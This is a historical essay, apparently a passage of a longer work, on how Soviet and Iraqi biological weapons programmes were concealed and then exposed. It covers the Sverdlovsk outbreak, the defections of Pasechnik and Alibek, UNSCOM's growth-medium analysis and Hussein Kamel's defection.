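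Many people outside government doubted that there had been a violation. The Carter and Reagan administrations sent six or seven formal protests, and the Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that Washington was harming the Convention and destroying détente. Soviet officials defended the meat story at Convention meetings in Geneva and later in the United States. Einsel (1988) told the CIA's leadership in *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* about a public meeting on the outbreak at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington, with more to follow at Johns Hopkins and Harvard. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, had tried through the Pugwash Conferences, an international association of scientists, to get permission to investigate the outbreak in the Soviet Union. He reported what he learned in *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986). Christopher Davis,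 who joined Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff in 1987, recalled in a television interview, Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis*, that academics had cast doubt on the suspicions and that the intelligence agencies had received a lot of criticism.

The doubters had some good reasons. The Reagan administration had also accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons for use in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan, and that charge was probably wrong. Milton Leitenberg, whose 2012 book with Raymond Zilinskas is the fullest history of the Soviet programme, concluded that it had never produced such poisons. His slides from a talk about the book are online (University of Maryland, 2013). The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, and many people took this to mean that the weapons did not work. Davis thought this was a myth, but the CIA had judged in 1969 that the Soviet military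 was sceptical about biological weapons.

Meselson could investigate properly only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported that Russian and American researchers spent two years interviewing survivors and had unique access to public health records. Their 1994 paper in *Science*, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the base to the edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. This is strong evidence of a leak from the base, but it does not establish what the army was making there or how much.

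Davis said that by the late 1980s he and his colleagues were sure the Soviet Union had a substantial secret programme. They knew "quite a lot of the bones" but few details, especially about weapons.

### Biopreparat and its staff

The programme dated from 1928. In 1971 Yuri Ovchinnikov, a well-connected biochemist, and several other scientists urged the Communist Party's Central Committee to apply new genetic engineering techniques to weapons. Soviet biology was weak at the time because the government had spent decades backing Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Leitenberg thinks the scientists were mainly competing for molecular research funding. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, similarly described them as playing "the military card". The leadership approved the plan at about the time it agreed to the Convention, and in 1973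 it set up Biopreparat as a civilian cover. When the Soviet Union ratified the Convention in 1975, it stated that it had no biological weapons, but it was starting to build what the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind.

About 15 per cent of the work at Biopreparat's institutes was civilian, which helped to hide the rest. People who worked there or lived nearby heard one of two cover stories. One was that the institute did civilian research. The other, itself a secret, was that it worked on defence against germ attack. Only employees with a special clearance officially learned that the work was offensive. At Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. Others could presumably guess. Igor Domaradski, who headed Biopreparat's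 research council, said in effect that only a child could have failed to see what the work was for.

Smithson, who has interviewed more than a hundred Soviet weapons scientists, wrote that many objected to the work but felt they could not leave without extreme consequences. One vomited within minutes of learning the work's purpose. The scientists had nobody to report the programme to, because censors reviewed everything the press printed and the parliament approved whatever the Party proposed. The KGB, the security service, had two departments in every institute. It told staff the United States was doing the same work, but never showed them evidence.

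Many of the programme's scientists may not have known there was a breach to report. Scientists in the military institutes knew about the Convention, but those in Biopreparat have said that nobody told them about it. This is at least plausible, because *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force without printing the articles that set out what it bans.

### Pasechnik's defection

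Vladimir Pasechnik was 38 when he was offered his own institute in Leningrad, his home city, in 1975. It took him until 1980 to get enough staff, equipment and buildings to begin in earnest. He said nobody told him directly what the institute was for, and that he worked it out from the top-secret documents he received as director. He also said he learned of the treaty only after defecting. This is hard to check, though it fits what other Biopreparat scientists have said. He said he left out of "disgust" with the work and a wish to "help stop the programme".

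Pasechnik defected in October 1989, during a trip abroad. Zilinskas (2006), in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*, wrote that he turned up at the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum, and that British intelligence checked his identity and flew him to England a few hours later. Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, reported that he defected on a business trip to Britain. The Paris account is more detailed and probably right. The British may have preferred to keep his route secret in 1993.

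Davis and colleagues from several departments questioned Pasechnik over a number of months. Western analysts had been arguing about whether Soviet biological weapons were meant for the battlefield (tactical) or the enemy's homeland (strategic). Davis recalled that his heart sank when he read the first message about Pasechnik, because it showed that the programme was at least partly strategic.

Pasechnik explained how the institutes divided the work. Obolensk, near Moscow, handled dangerous bacteria, Koltsovo handled viruses, and the military tested the results on animals on an island in the Aral Sea. His own institute studied how to make the agents more effective as weapons, and used harmless vaccine strains because it was in the middle of a city. From 1985 it worked mainly on plague, and tried to create a strain that antibiotics could not treat. He put Biopreparat's staff at 25,000 and its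 budget at 100 million roubles a year. The Federation of American Scientists has written that he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. That figure can only be rough, but it agrees with Davis's recollection that the scale had been the missing information.

The British could check some of this at once against a decade of their own intelligence. He also seems not to have exaggerated, as defectors tend to. He said the work on resistant plague had not succeeded by the time he left, and that he doubted the weapons would be effective in battle, because the disease takes too long to develop. Better confirmation came in 1992, when two more insiders defected and Russia told the United Nations that offensive research had taken place at Leningrad, Obolensk and Koltsovo. Even then, some people at his old institute denied it. When Urban visited in December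 1992, the new director told him the institute had never had any direct contact with making biological weapons, but another scientist whispered to Urban not to believe the director.

A remark by Pasechnik also prompted the CIA to study what Soviet leaders had believed after 1969, and officials rediscovered an American deception. From about 1965 to 1971, American agencies had used double agents to mislead Moscow about their biological research. After President Nixon ended the weapons programme in 1969, they added the false claim that it continued in secret. Leitenberg called this "inconceivably stupid". But he found no mention of the deception in the available Politburo papers and no informant who had heard of it, so it is unclear whether it influenced the Soviet decision to expand.

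The British government kept Pasechnik's name secret for more than three years. Urban's article in the *Spectator*, dated 23 January 1993, named him, quoted an interview with him and said that the British press had never mentioned him before. He also spoke to the BBC's *Newsnight*. Zilinskas, citing a British newspaper, wrongly dated Pasechnik's first public identification to 1994. Unless someone outside Britain named him earlier, the right year is 1993.

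*Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001) reported that Pasechnik died of a stroke in Wiltshire in November 2001. He was far safer after his disclosure than Vanunu was, but the British and American governments decided what to do with his information, and the public heard nothing of it for three years.

### Private pressure on Gorbachev

Soviet officials realised what Pasechnik could tell the British. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal papers collected by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee staff member. They show that senior officials decided in December 1989 to keep attributing the Sverdlovsk accident to natural causes. On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov,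 objected that there had been no accident at the base, and that an exchange would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. Within a week, the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, had withdrawn the proposed wording.

President Bush and Margaret Thatcher authorised a formal protest, which their ambassadors delivered in Moscow on 14 May 1990. The ambassadors said their governments had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons programme. Both governments kept the protest private and told Soviet officials they wanted to settle the matter quietly. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a letter about the programme, which Gorbachev had requested. Hoffman considers the letter very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners. Zaikov also claimed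 that the United States was doing the same work.

Historians disagree about how much Gorbachev already knew. Zilinskas wrote that in 1987 he approved a secret decree to scale the programme back gradually. Smithson, who relied partly on Alibek, wrote that in the winter of 1987 he approved a billion-dollar five-year plan for new agents and factories. Both may be partly right. According to Leitenberg's account of the Katayev papers, the Politburo was planning by November 1986 to destroy the stockpiles, because it expected a future treaty on chemical weapons to bring in foreign inspectors. The Defence Ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated delays, and advanced research continued. Leitenberg listed Gorbachev, Yazov, Zaikov and the KGB chief, Vladimir Kryuchkov, as the four people who knew everything, which would mean that Yazov's denial in January was a lie.

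On 17 May James Baker, the US secretary of state, raised the subject with Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, and handed him a short paper. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be so, but would check. Bush discussed it privately with Gorbachev at Camp David on 2 June. Soviet officials then met twice in Zaikov's office to draft a reply, and on 1 August Shevardnadze told Baker, "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs Shevardnadze alluded to an unpleasant story that he did not intend to tell, and wrote that lying was always unproductive.

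Alibek, then a colonel named Alibekov, also helped with the denials. He went to the Foreign Ministry to show Karpov Biopreparat's draft answer. By Alibek's account, Karpov told him that he knew who Alibekov was and that "none of what is written here is true".

Bush and Thatcher could have made the accusation public, but they needed Gorbachev's cooperation over Germany and arms control, and his position was weakening. Leitenberg thinks that by 1991 Gorbachev was too weak and too poorly informed to overrule the army and the KGB. Keeping the matter quiet avoided embarrassing him, but it also let Soviet officials lie with few consequences. In response to the protests, and after long negotiations, Moscow agreed to let British and American experts visit four Biopreparat sites.

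### The visits of January 1991

Davis was on the small team that spent two weeks in January 1991 touring an institute in Leningrad, two south of Moscow and Vector at Koltsovo. Biopreparat had been preparing for such a visit for years. In another interview, Frontline's *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, Alibek said that in about 1986 the government asked Biopreparat whether foreigners could see some of the sites without discovering what they were for. Many of Biopreparat's scientists and managers thought they could not.

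The hosts removed everything incriminating and cleaned the buildings. They used up the visitors' limited time with long speeches, banned video and took any photographs themselves. They said that anything suspicious was for medicine, industry or defence against germ attack. The visitors still noticed guns on the guardroom wall at one supposedly civilian institute. Obolensk was huge and had a large steel chamber with a thick door like a submarine's. When Davis asked for a light inside the chamber, his hosts said that the bulb or the switch was broken. A colleague passed him a small torch, and one of the hosts grabbed his hand and held on for several minutes, perhaps thinking the torch was a secret sampling device. The inside of the door was badly dented. Davis thought test explosions had caused the dents, but his hosts said workmen had hammered the door because it didn't fit.

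At Koltsovo the team asked about smallpox, which international agreement allowed only two laboratories, in Moscow and Atlanta, to keep. The staff mentioned work on smallpox DNA but denied having the virus. They kept Davis's group waiting for about an hour while, he assumed, they telephoned their superiors for advice on how to answer. He concluded from the type of test chambers there that the institute was working on smallpox as a weapon.

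Each of these observations has a possible innocent explanation, and Davis conceded that scientists may study such viruses out of curiosity. The size of the sites and the context persuaded him, and he knew from Pasechnik's account what to look for. Alibek later confirmed the smallpox work, saying that Vector had been doing it in secret. He said he had asked the health minister to transfer the official Moscow samples to Vector so that the institute would have a legitimate reason to possess the virus.

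The team in the Soviet Union had an insider's description of the programme and left more suspicious than before, whereas the American scientists who visited Dimona had left reassured after being shown a similarly staged site.

Alibek was part of a Soviet team that visited former American weapons sites in December 1991. He had believed that the United States still had a biological weapons programme, but he saw abandoned buildings, and he knew that Soviet intelligence had no other sites to suggest. He said that General Valentin Yevstigneyev, of the military directorate that ran the Soviet programme, had told his subordinates they would lose their jobs if they found no evidence of an American one. Alibek reported that there was none, and resigned from the army in January 1992 and from Biopreparat in February. Davis thought that some of the other visitors were convinced too, but that hardliners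 had persuaded Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, to keep something in reserve.

### Yeltsin's admission and the Trilateral Agreement

American officials gave Russia's foreign minister, Andrei Kozyrev, a CIA summary of the programme at the end of 1991. On a visit to London in early 1992, Yeltsin told the British, including the foreign secretary, Douglas Hurd, that the programme was still going on. According to Davis, Yeltsin felt that Gorbachev had deceived him. He said he would close the sites, wanted their chiefs sacked and hoped to find the scientists useful civilian work. In April he signed a decree banning the programme. (Leitenberg dates it to 11 April and Zilinskas's 2006 article to 19 April.) This was Moscow's first admission of an offensive programme, two and a half years after Pasechnik's defection.

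Yeltsin did not follow this up effectively. He put Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general from the chemical weapons programme, in charge of the commission that was to carry out the decree. Yevstigneyev and Yuri Kalinin, the general who ran Biopreparat, had recommended that Russia continue the programme. Yeltsin promised to dismiss all three, but never did. In a private letter of 24 August 1992, which Urban obtained, Hurd and the acting US secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, told Kozyrev that they feared some of the work was continuing covertly and without Yeltsin's knowledge. Gregory Berdennikov, a senior official in Russia's Foreign Ministry, told Urban that the ministry did not really know what was happening at Biopreparat. "When we speak to those people they say 'no'," he said.

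Another defector, apparently from Pasechnik's old institute, provided information that helped London and Washington get talks in Moscow that September, where Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Agreement. Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the Convention, said that experimental production lines had operated until March 1992, and promised access to military as well as civilian sites. Visits between 1992 and 1994 confirmed British and American beliefs about the civilian sites.

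Western experts never got into the military institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk. The agreement let each side visit the other's sites, and Russian negotiators used this to delay. They insisted on settling definitions and detailed rules before anyone visited a military base, arguing that the lack of such rules had led to false accusations after the earlier visits. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories abroad. When the Russian Foreign Ministry's negotiators agreed to something, the Defence Ministry and the military-industrial commission reversed it. By 1996 Yeltsin had made clear to President Clinton that he did not want to hear about the matter again.

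Leitenberg thinks that Yeltsin was either never serious or completely incompetent. James Goodby, an American ambassador who dealt with Russia, said more kindly that Yeltsin "didn't run his own government". Theriot's review of the 2012 history quoted its warning that the Defence Ministry retains some ability to maintain the offensive programme, "to an unknown extent". Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that since Vladimir Putin became president, high-level Russian officials have gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

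### What Alibek added

Alibek defected to the United States in the autumn of 1992, after Yeltsin's admission and the decree. By then the programme's existence was known, and Pasechnik had already described much of Biopreparat. Even so, some people in Washington credited Alibek with the first real information about the programme's scope, and in his memoir, *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), he claimed to have given American officials their first comprehensive picture of it. There is some truth in this. Pasechnik knew his own institute and what its director needed to know about the others. Alibek had run a production plant and then helped manage the whole organisation from 1988 to 1992, so he knew how it was structured, what it could produce and how it dealt with the military.

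Many of the figures quoted for the programme's size come at least partly from Alibek. Smithson, who drew on *Biohazard* and other sources, put it at about 65,000 people in 40 to 50 facilities, of whom roughly 30,000 worked for Biopreparat, 15,000 for the military directorate and 10,000 on weapons against crops and livestock. By her figures, Biopreparat had slightly under half the staff. In his testimony to Congress, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, Alibek (1998) said it had more than half, but Zilinskas called the military side the larger and more important part. Other estimates give a total of about 40,000. All of these totals imply a programme larger than almost anyone outside government suspected in 1988.

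Officials trusted Alibek most on work he had done himself, particularly his years of work on anthrax. The CIA and the Pentagon thought he exaggerated how much agent the Soviet Union made or could make in a year. But when Americans later visited Stepnogorsk, the plant in Kazakhstan that he had once run, they found fermenters four storeys high and a very large production capacity. Alibek distinguished between weapons in storage and plants on standby that could start up on a special order, but people who repeat his figures often leave out that distinction. He said the Soviet Union had destroyed its stockpile by the end of the 1980s, which roughly matches Leitenberg's estimate of between 1989 and 1991.

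Alibek's best-known claim about weapons has not held up. He said that in 1988 the Soviet military decided to arm the SS-18, its largest intercontinental missile, with smallpox and plague. Leitenberg rejected this, writing that work on such a warhead had begun in the 1970s but stalled and was never completed. American intelligence does not believe the weapon existed, and Alibek did not mention it in his debriefings. Smithson still repeated the claim in 2025, and Davis treated it as an established achievement when an interviewer raised it.

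The 2012 history is also more cautious about genetic engineering. Leitenberg found that all the agents the Soviet Union produced for its stockpile came from the older programme and were not genetically modified. Scientists had tested newer agents and had them ready by about 1990, when political events intervened. Alibek's accounts of engineered viruses may therefore be broadly right about the research but misleading about what the army had available. Davis was more open to these accounts than Leitenberg, but when asked about Alibek's claim that scientists had combined smallpox with other viruses, he placed it "right at the edge" of what they were attempting.

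Alibek had less evidence for his claims about events after he left. *Selling the threat of bioterrorism*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported his warnings that specialists from the Soviet programme had gone to Iraq and North Korea, and that both countries might have anthrax and smallpox. He was wrong about Iraq. Leitenberg found that little had spread from the programme after 1992. He identified about ten or twelve people who had gone to Iran, none of them from Biopreparat's four main institutes, and found no transfers of germs. Alibek also believed that Russia was still working on biological weapons, partly because it kept its military sites closed. That secrecy is a good reason for suspicion, but Alibek had no first-hand knowledge of what went on inside the sites after 1992.

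By the late 1990s Alibek was a public figure. He worked as a manager at Battelle, a large research contractor, and helped to persuade Congress to spend billions of dollars on defences against germ attack. The Los Angeles Times counted about $28 million in federal grants and contracts linked to him. He therefore had a financial interest in the threat being taken seriously, though he may have sincerely believed everything he said. That interest does not discredit what he told his debriefers in 1992, before he had a reputation or a business to protect, so his failure to mention the missile then counts heavily against that claim. Pasechnik had no comparable incentive. He lived quietly and published no sensational memoir, and far fewer of his claims are in dispute.

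Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book is the best available check on Pasechnik's and Alibek's accounts. According to CISSM, the University of Maryland's centre for security studies, it draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers, and declassified American and British documents. The Central Committee papers are the strongest of these sources, because officials wrote them for each other and had no reason to exaggerate for foreigners, although Zaikov's letter shows that they sometimes misled each other too. The book is not fully independent of the two men, because its interviews were mostly with people in Biopreparat, who shared its blind spots.

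Zilinskas wrote in 2006 that no one from the Soviet Defence Ministry had spoken truthfully in public about the military side of the programme. Russian law punishes people who reveal secret work from before 1992, and the authorities arrested the chemist Vil Mirzayanov in 1992 for disclosing chemical weapons research. Leitenberg and Zilinskas therefore could not establish what the military intended to do with its biological weapons, including which countries it meant to use them against.

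## Iraq, 1991–1995: the inspectors' findings and Hussein Kamel's defection

In April 1995, the UN inspection body UNSCOM warned the Security Council that Iraq had probably made biological agents. Iraq admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme on 1 July, five weeks before Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, fled to Jordan. On 17 August, after he had fled but five days before UNSCOM questioned him, Iraq admitted to filling bombs and missile warheads with biological agents. UNSCOM's October report, reproduced in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), sets out this sequence. Many accounts instead credit Kamel with exposing the programme, saying that inspectors found almost nothing for four years until he told them what they had missed. His departure did make a great difference, mainly because of what the Iraqi government did once he was gone.

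### Secret destruction and hidden papers, 1991

In the summer of 1991 Iraq destroyed many of its banned weapons with no inspectors present, and did not tell UNSCOM until March 1992. This violated resolution 687 and left the inspectors dependent on Iraq's word for how many weapons there had been. Iraq declared that it had destroyed 89 long-range missiles when the real number was 83, apparently to hide missile tests and its own engine production.

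The government also hid its paperwork. In 1995, Iraqi officials admitted that in the summer of 1991 a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack up their important documents and hand them to the security services, who gave no receipts. Until then, Iraq had claimed that it had destroyed all these records. UNSCOM never believed this, because it could not imagine a state discarding every record of research and engineering that had cost billions of dollars.

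An insider may have helped the inspectors that year. According to a widely repeated account, an Iraqi engineer who had defected told American officials about sites where Iraq was using large magnets to enrich uranium, and IAEA inspectors then went looking for them. This is plausible, but UNSCOM's 1995 reports do not mention such an engineer or otherwise support the story. When Kamel mentioned the project to the inspectors in August 1995, he added that they already knew about it.

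### Seventeen missing tons

Iraq's biological weapons programme took the inspectors longest to uncover. Iraq claimed that it had run only a small military research programme, in which ten people at a site called Salman Pak wrote ten papers on three kinds of bacteria between 1986 and 1990. The Iraqi leadership estimated that UNSCOM began to learn what Iraq had bought abroad in the late 1980s around the autumn of 1994. Some of this information came from the governments of the supplying countries.

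A purchase of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to grow bacteria, exposed Iraq's biological weapons programme. A state import agency bought nearly 39,000 kilograms of it in 1988. Iraq said the purchase was for hospitals, which use growth medium to identify infections. In an April report (United Nations, 1995), UNSCOM tested this claim against Iraq's own figures. Iraqi hospitals had used less than 200 kilograms a year between 1987 and 1994, so the 1988 purchase would have lasted them at least 195 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five.

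The packaging was also unsuitable for hospitals. Growth medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally buy it in packets of a kilogram or less, but this had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order left out the types that hospitals use most, and the types it included were suitable for making anthrax and botulinum toxin, which Iraq admitted to having studied. Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. But UNSCOM had evidence of more purchases in large packages in 1989 and 1990. It also noticed that the health ministry had kept buying small quantities for itself, including a few kilograms of two types only months after the import agency bought more than two tons of them.

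Inspectors found about 22 tons of the growth medium in storage, which left 17 tons to explain. Iraq said that it had sent the 17 tons to provincial hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the Gulf War, along with the records of its delivery and use. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. The government had not sent the looted hospitals any replacements, although it had tons of the medium in good condition. Iraq produced documents to show that the health ministry had received the medium, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

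UNSCOM had similar doubts about a plant called Al Hakam, which Iraq said it had built to make animal feed. The designs included costly safety features that a feed factory would not need, such as filters for the air leaving the animal house. Iraq had never publicly announced the plant or let a foreign contractor visit, and it had lied to a supplier about where one piece of equipment was going. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of the laboratory building, Iraqi officials said that this one page was lost.

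UNSCOM concluded from this evidence that there was a high risk that Iraq had used at least some of the growth medium to make agents for weapons. The reasoning was good because it rested on records that sellers outside Iraq could confirm, and Iraq's attempts to explain those records made its position worse. But growth medium is only an ingredient. UNSCOM could not tell from the missing tons how much agent Iraq had made or whether it had put any into bombs, and did not claim to.

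### What Iraq's leaders said in private

Saddam recorded many of his meetings, and American forces captured the tapes after the 2003 invasion. On a tape from 2 May 1995, his most senior colleagues discuss UNSCOM's April report. The transcript, the Wilson Center's *Saddam Hussein Meeting with the Revolutionary Council* (1995), identifies speakers only by number, but the context makes clear that the second speaker is Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, who was responsible for dealing with the UN.

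Aziz said that, since this was a meeting of the country's highest leadership, he could acknowledge that "we did actually produce biological weapons". He said UNSCOM had correctly concluded that the imported material was for that purpose and not for medical use. Much like the inspectors, he reasoned that the health ministry might use 200 kilograms in a year but not 37 tons. He added that the inspectors knew from experience that Iraqi officials were efficient and precise, and would hardly believe they had bought 37 tons by accident.

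This is an unusually good check on the inspectors' reasoning, because Aziz had no reason to flatter them and did not expect outsiders to hear him. He was more critical of their first three years, saying that UNSCOM had itself closed the biological file before it learned about the purchases, and that it had too few experts and too little equipment for the job. Saddam remarked that foreigners could find out about these materials sooner than about other things because Iraq had bought them in the West.

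Kamel attended the same meeting and argued for a confrontation. He complained that Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM, raised a new issue each time Iraq settled the last one. He said the world ignored Iraq's suffering and paid attention only when Iraq caused a problem, so "we should start trouble with them". He wanted to tell the permanent members of the Security Council that Ekeus was a liar.

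In another recording, Kamel said of the deception, "We did not reveal all that we have," then listed false figures for the types of weapons, the imports and the production. ABC News' *Saddam's Secret Tapes* (2006) dated that meeting to late April or May 1995. AP reported on a captured transcript in which a "Comrade Husayn", very likely Kamel, discussed with Saddam when it would be best to lie to inspectors. The catalogue entry for the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995) describes a similar discussion, mostly about the biological file, and dates it to 5 February 1995. That may be a mistake for 2 May, with the day and month swapped.

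### From the July admission to the chicken house

By early summer Iraq was trying to trade disclosure of its biological weapons programme for an end to sanctions. Aziz told Ekeus at the end of May that Iraq would address the biological issue in late June if UNSCOM first declared the chemical and missile files closed and the IAEA closed the nuclear one. Ekeus did not fully meet these terms, but in the United Nations' *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995), dated 20 June, he wrote that most of the work on missiles and chemical weapons was done and that Iraq's silence on biology was the main obstacle.

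Aziz decided that this was encouraging enough. On 1 July Iraqi officials gave Ekeus a short oral account of an offensive biological programme, which they said had run from April 1986 to September 1990 and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. They firmly denied weaponisation. Later that month an UNSCOM team went to Baghdad to read a draft of the written version. The team noticed that the draft left out anything that might have shown that Iraq had filled weapons or that its armed forces were involved. They also suspected that Iraq had worked backwards from the missing growth medium to get its production figures. They strongly advised Iraq not to submit the document, but Iraq submitted it on 4 August.

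Meanwhile, Saddam threatened in a speech on 17 July that Iraq would stop cooperating unless the Council moved towards lifting sanctions, and a few days later his foreign minister set a deadline of 31 August. Aziz repeated the threat to Ekeus in Baghdad on 5 August and asked him to pass it on.

Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August and reached Amman the next day. Ekeus returned to New York on the 7th and told the Council about the ultimatum on the 10th. By then Kamel, the ultimatum's most likely supporter inside the regime, was already in Jordan. On 13 August General Amer Rashid, the oil minister and a former head of the military industries, wrote to Ekeus inviting him back. Rashid said the government had discovered that Kamel had been hiding important information by ordering technical staff to keep it from the inspectors, and from Aziz and Rashid himself. On 14 August Aziz cancelled the deadline.

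Ekeus arrived on 17 August, and that evening Iraqi officials withdrew the declaration they had given him thirteen days earlier. Iraq now said that in December 1990 it had begun filling 166 bombs and 25 warheads for the Al Hussein, its longer-range version of the Soviet Scud missile. A hundred of the bombs held botulinum toxin, 50 held anthrax and 16 held aflatoxin, a fungal poison that causes liver cancer. The warheads held the same three agents. Iraq had sent these weapons to four locations in early January 1991 and kept them there throughout the Gulf War. It also said it had produced at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of anthrax in total.

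UNSCOM stressed that all these numbers came from Iraq and still needed checking. Iraqi officials said someone gave an oral order in May or June 1991 to destroy the biological weapons, but nobody could remember the exact date. In late August they showed inspectors a place where they said they had destroyed the warheads, then changed their story and could no longer say for certain where the destruction had happened.

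For three days Ekeus received new information but no documents. He complained about this publicly on 20 August, just before leaving. Soon afterwards Rashid asked him to stop on the way to the airfield at a farm that Rashid said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, Ekeus's team found wooden and metal boxes full of papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and photographs, along with some banned missile parts. Most of the well over half a million pages concerned the nuclear programme, but many covered chemical weapons and missiles, and a smaller number covered biology.

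The contents of the boxes make it hard to believe Rashid's claim that the farm was Kamel's private hoard. UNSCOM judged that most of the non-nuclear papers came from the sites that had done the work, which fits the 1991 order to hand documents to the security services. The headquarters files of the Military Industrialisation Corporation, which Kamel had run, were missing, and it would be odd for a man hiding papers on his own account to leave out those from his own office. Since Kamel directed the programmes, he could certainly have had a part in the hiding, but he is unlikely to have done it alone or without Saddam's approval.

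The larger claim, that Kamel had deceived the rest of the leadership, was false. In May Aziz had told Saddam what the growth medium was for. In the *Aziz-Butler 3 August Talks*, held in 1998, Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, reminded Aziz that Aziz had said he personally ordered Iraq's denials about biological weapons. Iraq still kept to the story about Kamel. Al-Saadi (1998), writing as an adviser to Saddam in *The Concealment Theory and Priority Issues*, said the defection had alerted the government to documents Kamel and others had kept without its knowledge. Al-Saadi was probably the "Saadi" Kamel had named as directly involved in the biological programme.

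More likely, the government suddenly opened up because it feared what Kamel would say and wanted to say it first, in a version that blamed him. UNSCOM took no firm position on Iraq's reasons, but the order of events supports this explanation. Baghdad changed course within a week of his departure and made its largest biological disclosure before any UN official had spoken to him. He may have talked to Jordanian and American officials by then. The Iraqi government could not know how much he had told them and had to assume he would eventually tell everything.

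### Three hours in Amman

Ekeus stopped in Amman on his way back to New York and met Kamel on the evening of 22 August. With him were Maurizio Zifferero, who led the IAEA's work in Iraq, and Nikita Smidovich of UNSCOM, who took notes. An official from the Jordanian royal court interpreted. The meeting lasted about three hours, whereas British officials had questioned Pasechnik for months. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), which is Smidovich's record and not a verbatim transcript, Kamel cut off the questions about weapons by saying that this was enough for one day, but then talked at length about the regime. The next day Reuters (1995) filmed Ekeus telling journalists that he and Kamel had not discussed Iraq's legitimate defences. In October UNSCOM described the meeting in two sentences, the second of which was "Useful information was obtained."

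On biological weapons, Kamel mostly agreed with what Baghdad had already admitted. Ekeus told him that UNSCOM knew Iraq had filled bombs in December 1990, and Kamel said yes, at the chemical weapons plant at Muthanna. Asked about missile warheads, he said there had been very few, and when Ekeus suggested 25, he agreed. His agreement is poor evidence for the number, since he may simply have accepted Ekeus's figure. He did volunteer some names and places, and said anthrax had been the main focus. On other agents, he kept saying he couldn't remember the medical terms.

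Kamel was more useful where the inspectors and Baghdad still disagreed. Iraq had insisted that it developed its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it, at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre. Zifferero suspected a site called Rashdiyah, which had belonged to the agriculture ministry. Kamel confirmed that the work was done at Rashdiyah and said that officials had named Tuwaitha to divert attention. When Zifferero asked why, Kamel replied, "It was the strategy to hide, not to reveal the sites."

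Other information seems to have been new to the inspectors. Kamel said that Saddam's special guards were hiding two Scud launchers, one of them dismantled, in the same place as computer disks about the nuclear programme. He did not know the location, but said that Saddam's son Qusay did. He also said that staff of the military industries had taken documents home, so UNSCOM would face "a new war of searches". He mentioned an engine design for a missile with a range of 3,000 kilometres, about five weeks before Iraq disclosed missile designs with that range to UNSCOM. A major who had left Iraq with him confirmed hiding two moulds for missile parts on his own farm until 1992.

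Kamel also reported that Iraq was still looking abroad for gyroscopes, which keep a missile on course, and had approached Ukraine. Smidovich already had a copy of the agreement. Ekeus later told the Middle East Quarterly that inspectors had recovered gyroscopes from the River Tigris, where the authorities had dumped them after a businessman brought them in through Jordan in 1995.

Kamel was wrong about the nerve agent VX, or had forgotten. He said that Iraq put VX into bombs in the last days of its war with Iran, which ended in 1988, and then stopped. He said there might have been a little chemical production before the Gulf War, but he did not remember any. After studying the farm papers and confronting Iraqi officials in September, UNSCOM concluded that the VX programme had run without a break from May 1985 to December 1990 and had reached industrial scale. Kamel also said that Iraq had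 made no test flights with biological or chemical warheads, then conceded that there might have been one with a chemical warhead. Iraq later admitted to three such flights.

Some of this may have been honest ignorance, as he ran a very large organisation and said that he had never attended a test. His account of the nuclear programme is more suspicious. Iraqi officials had just told the IAEA that soon after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, Kamel had started a rushed government effort to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under international safeguards. When Zifferero asked about the project, Kamel said the story was not true. He had an obvious reason to deny it, though the officials also had an obvious reason to blame him. Zifferero also showed him a faxed document about the nuclear programme, which Kamel dismissed as false, as the IAEA had already done.

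Kamel's most important claim, that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, got little attention at the time. When Smidovich asked whether Iraq had destroyed its weapons and biological agents, Kamel replied, "nothing remained". Later he said he had ordered the destruction of all the chemical weapons himself, and that "All weapons - biological, chemical, missile, nuclear were destroyed." He said Iraq had kept the means to start again, including missile blueprints, moulds and the two launchers, which he called the first step back to production. American and British leaders who later cited his defection as proof of the danger from Iraq usually left out his claim that the weapons had been destroyed.

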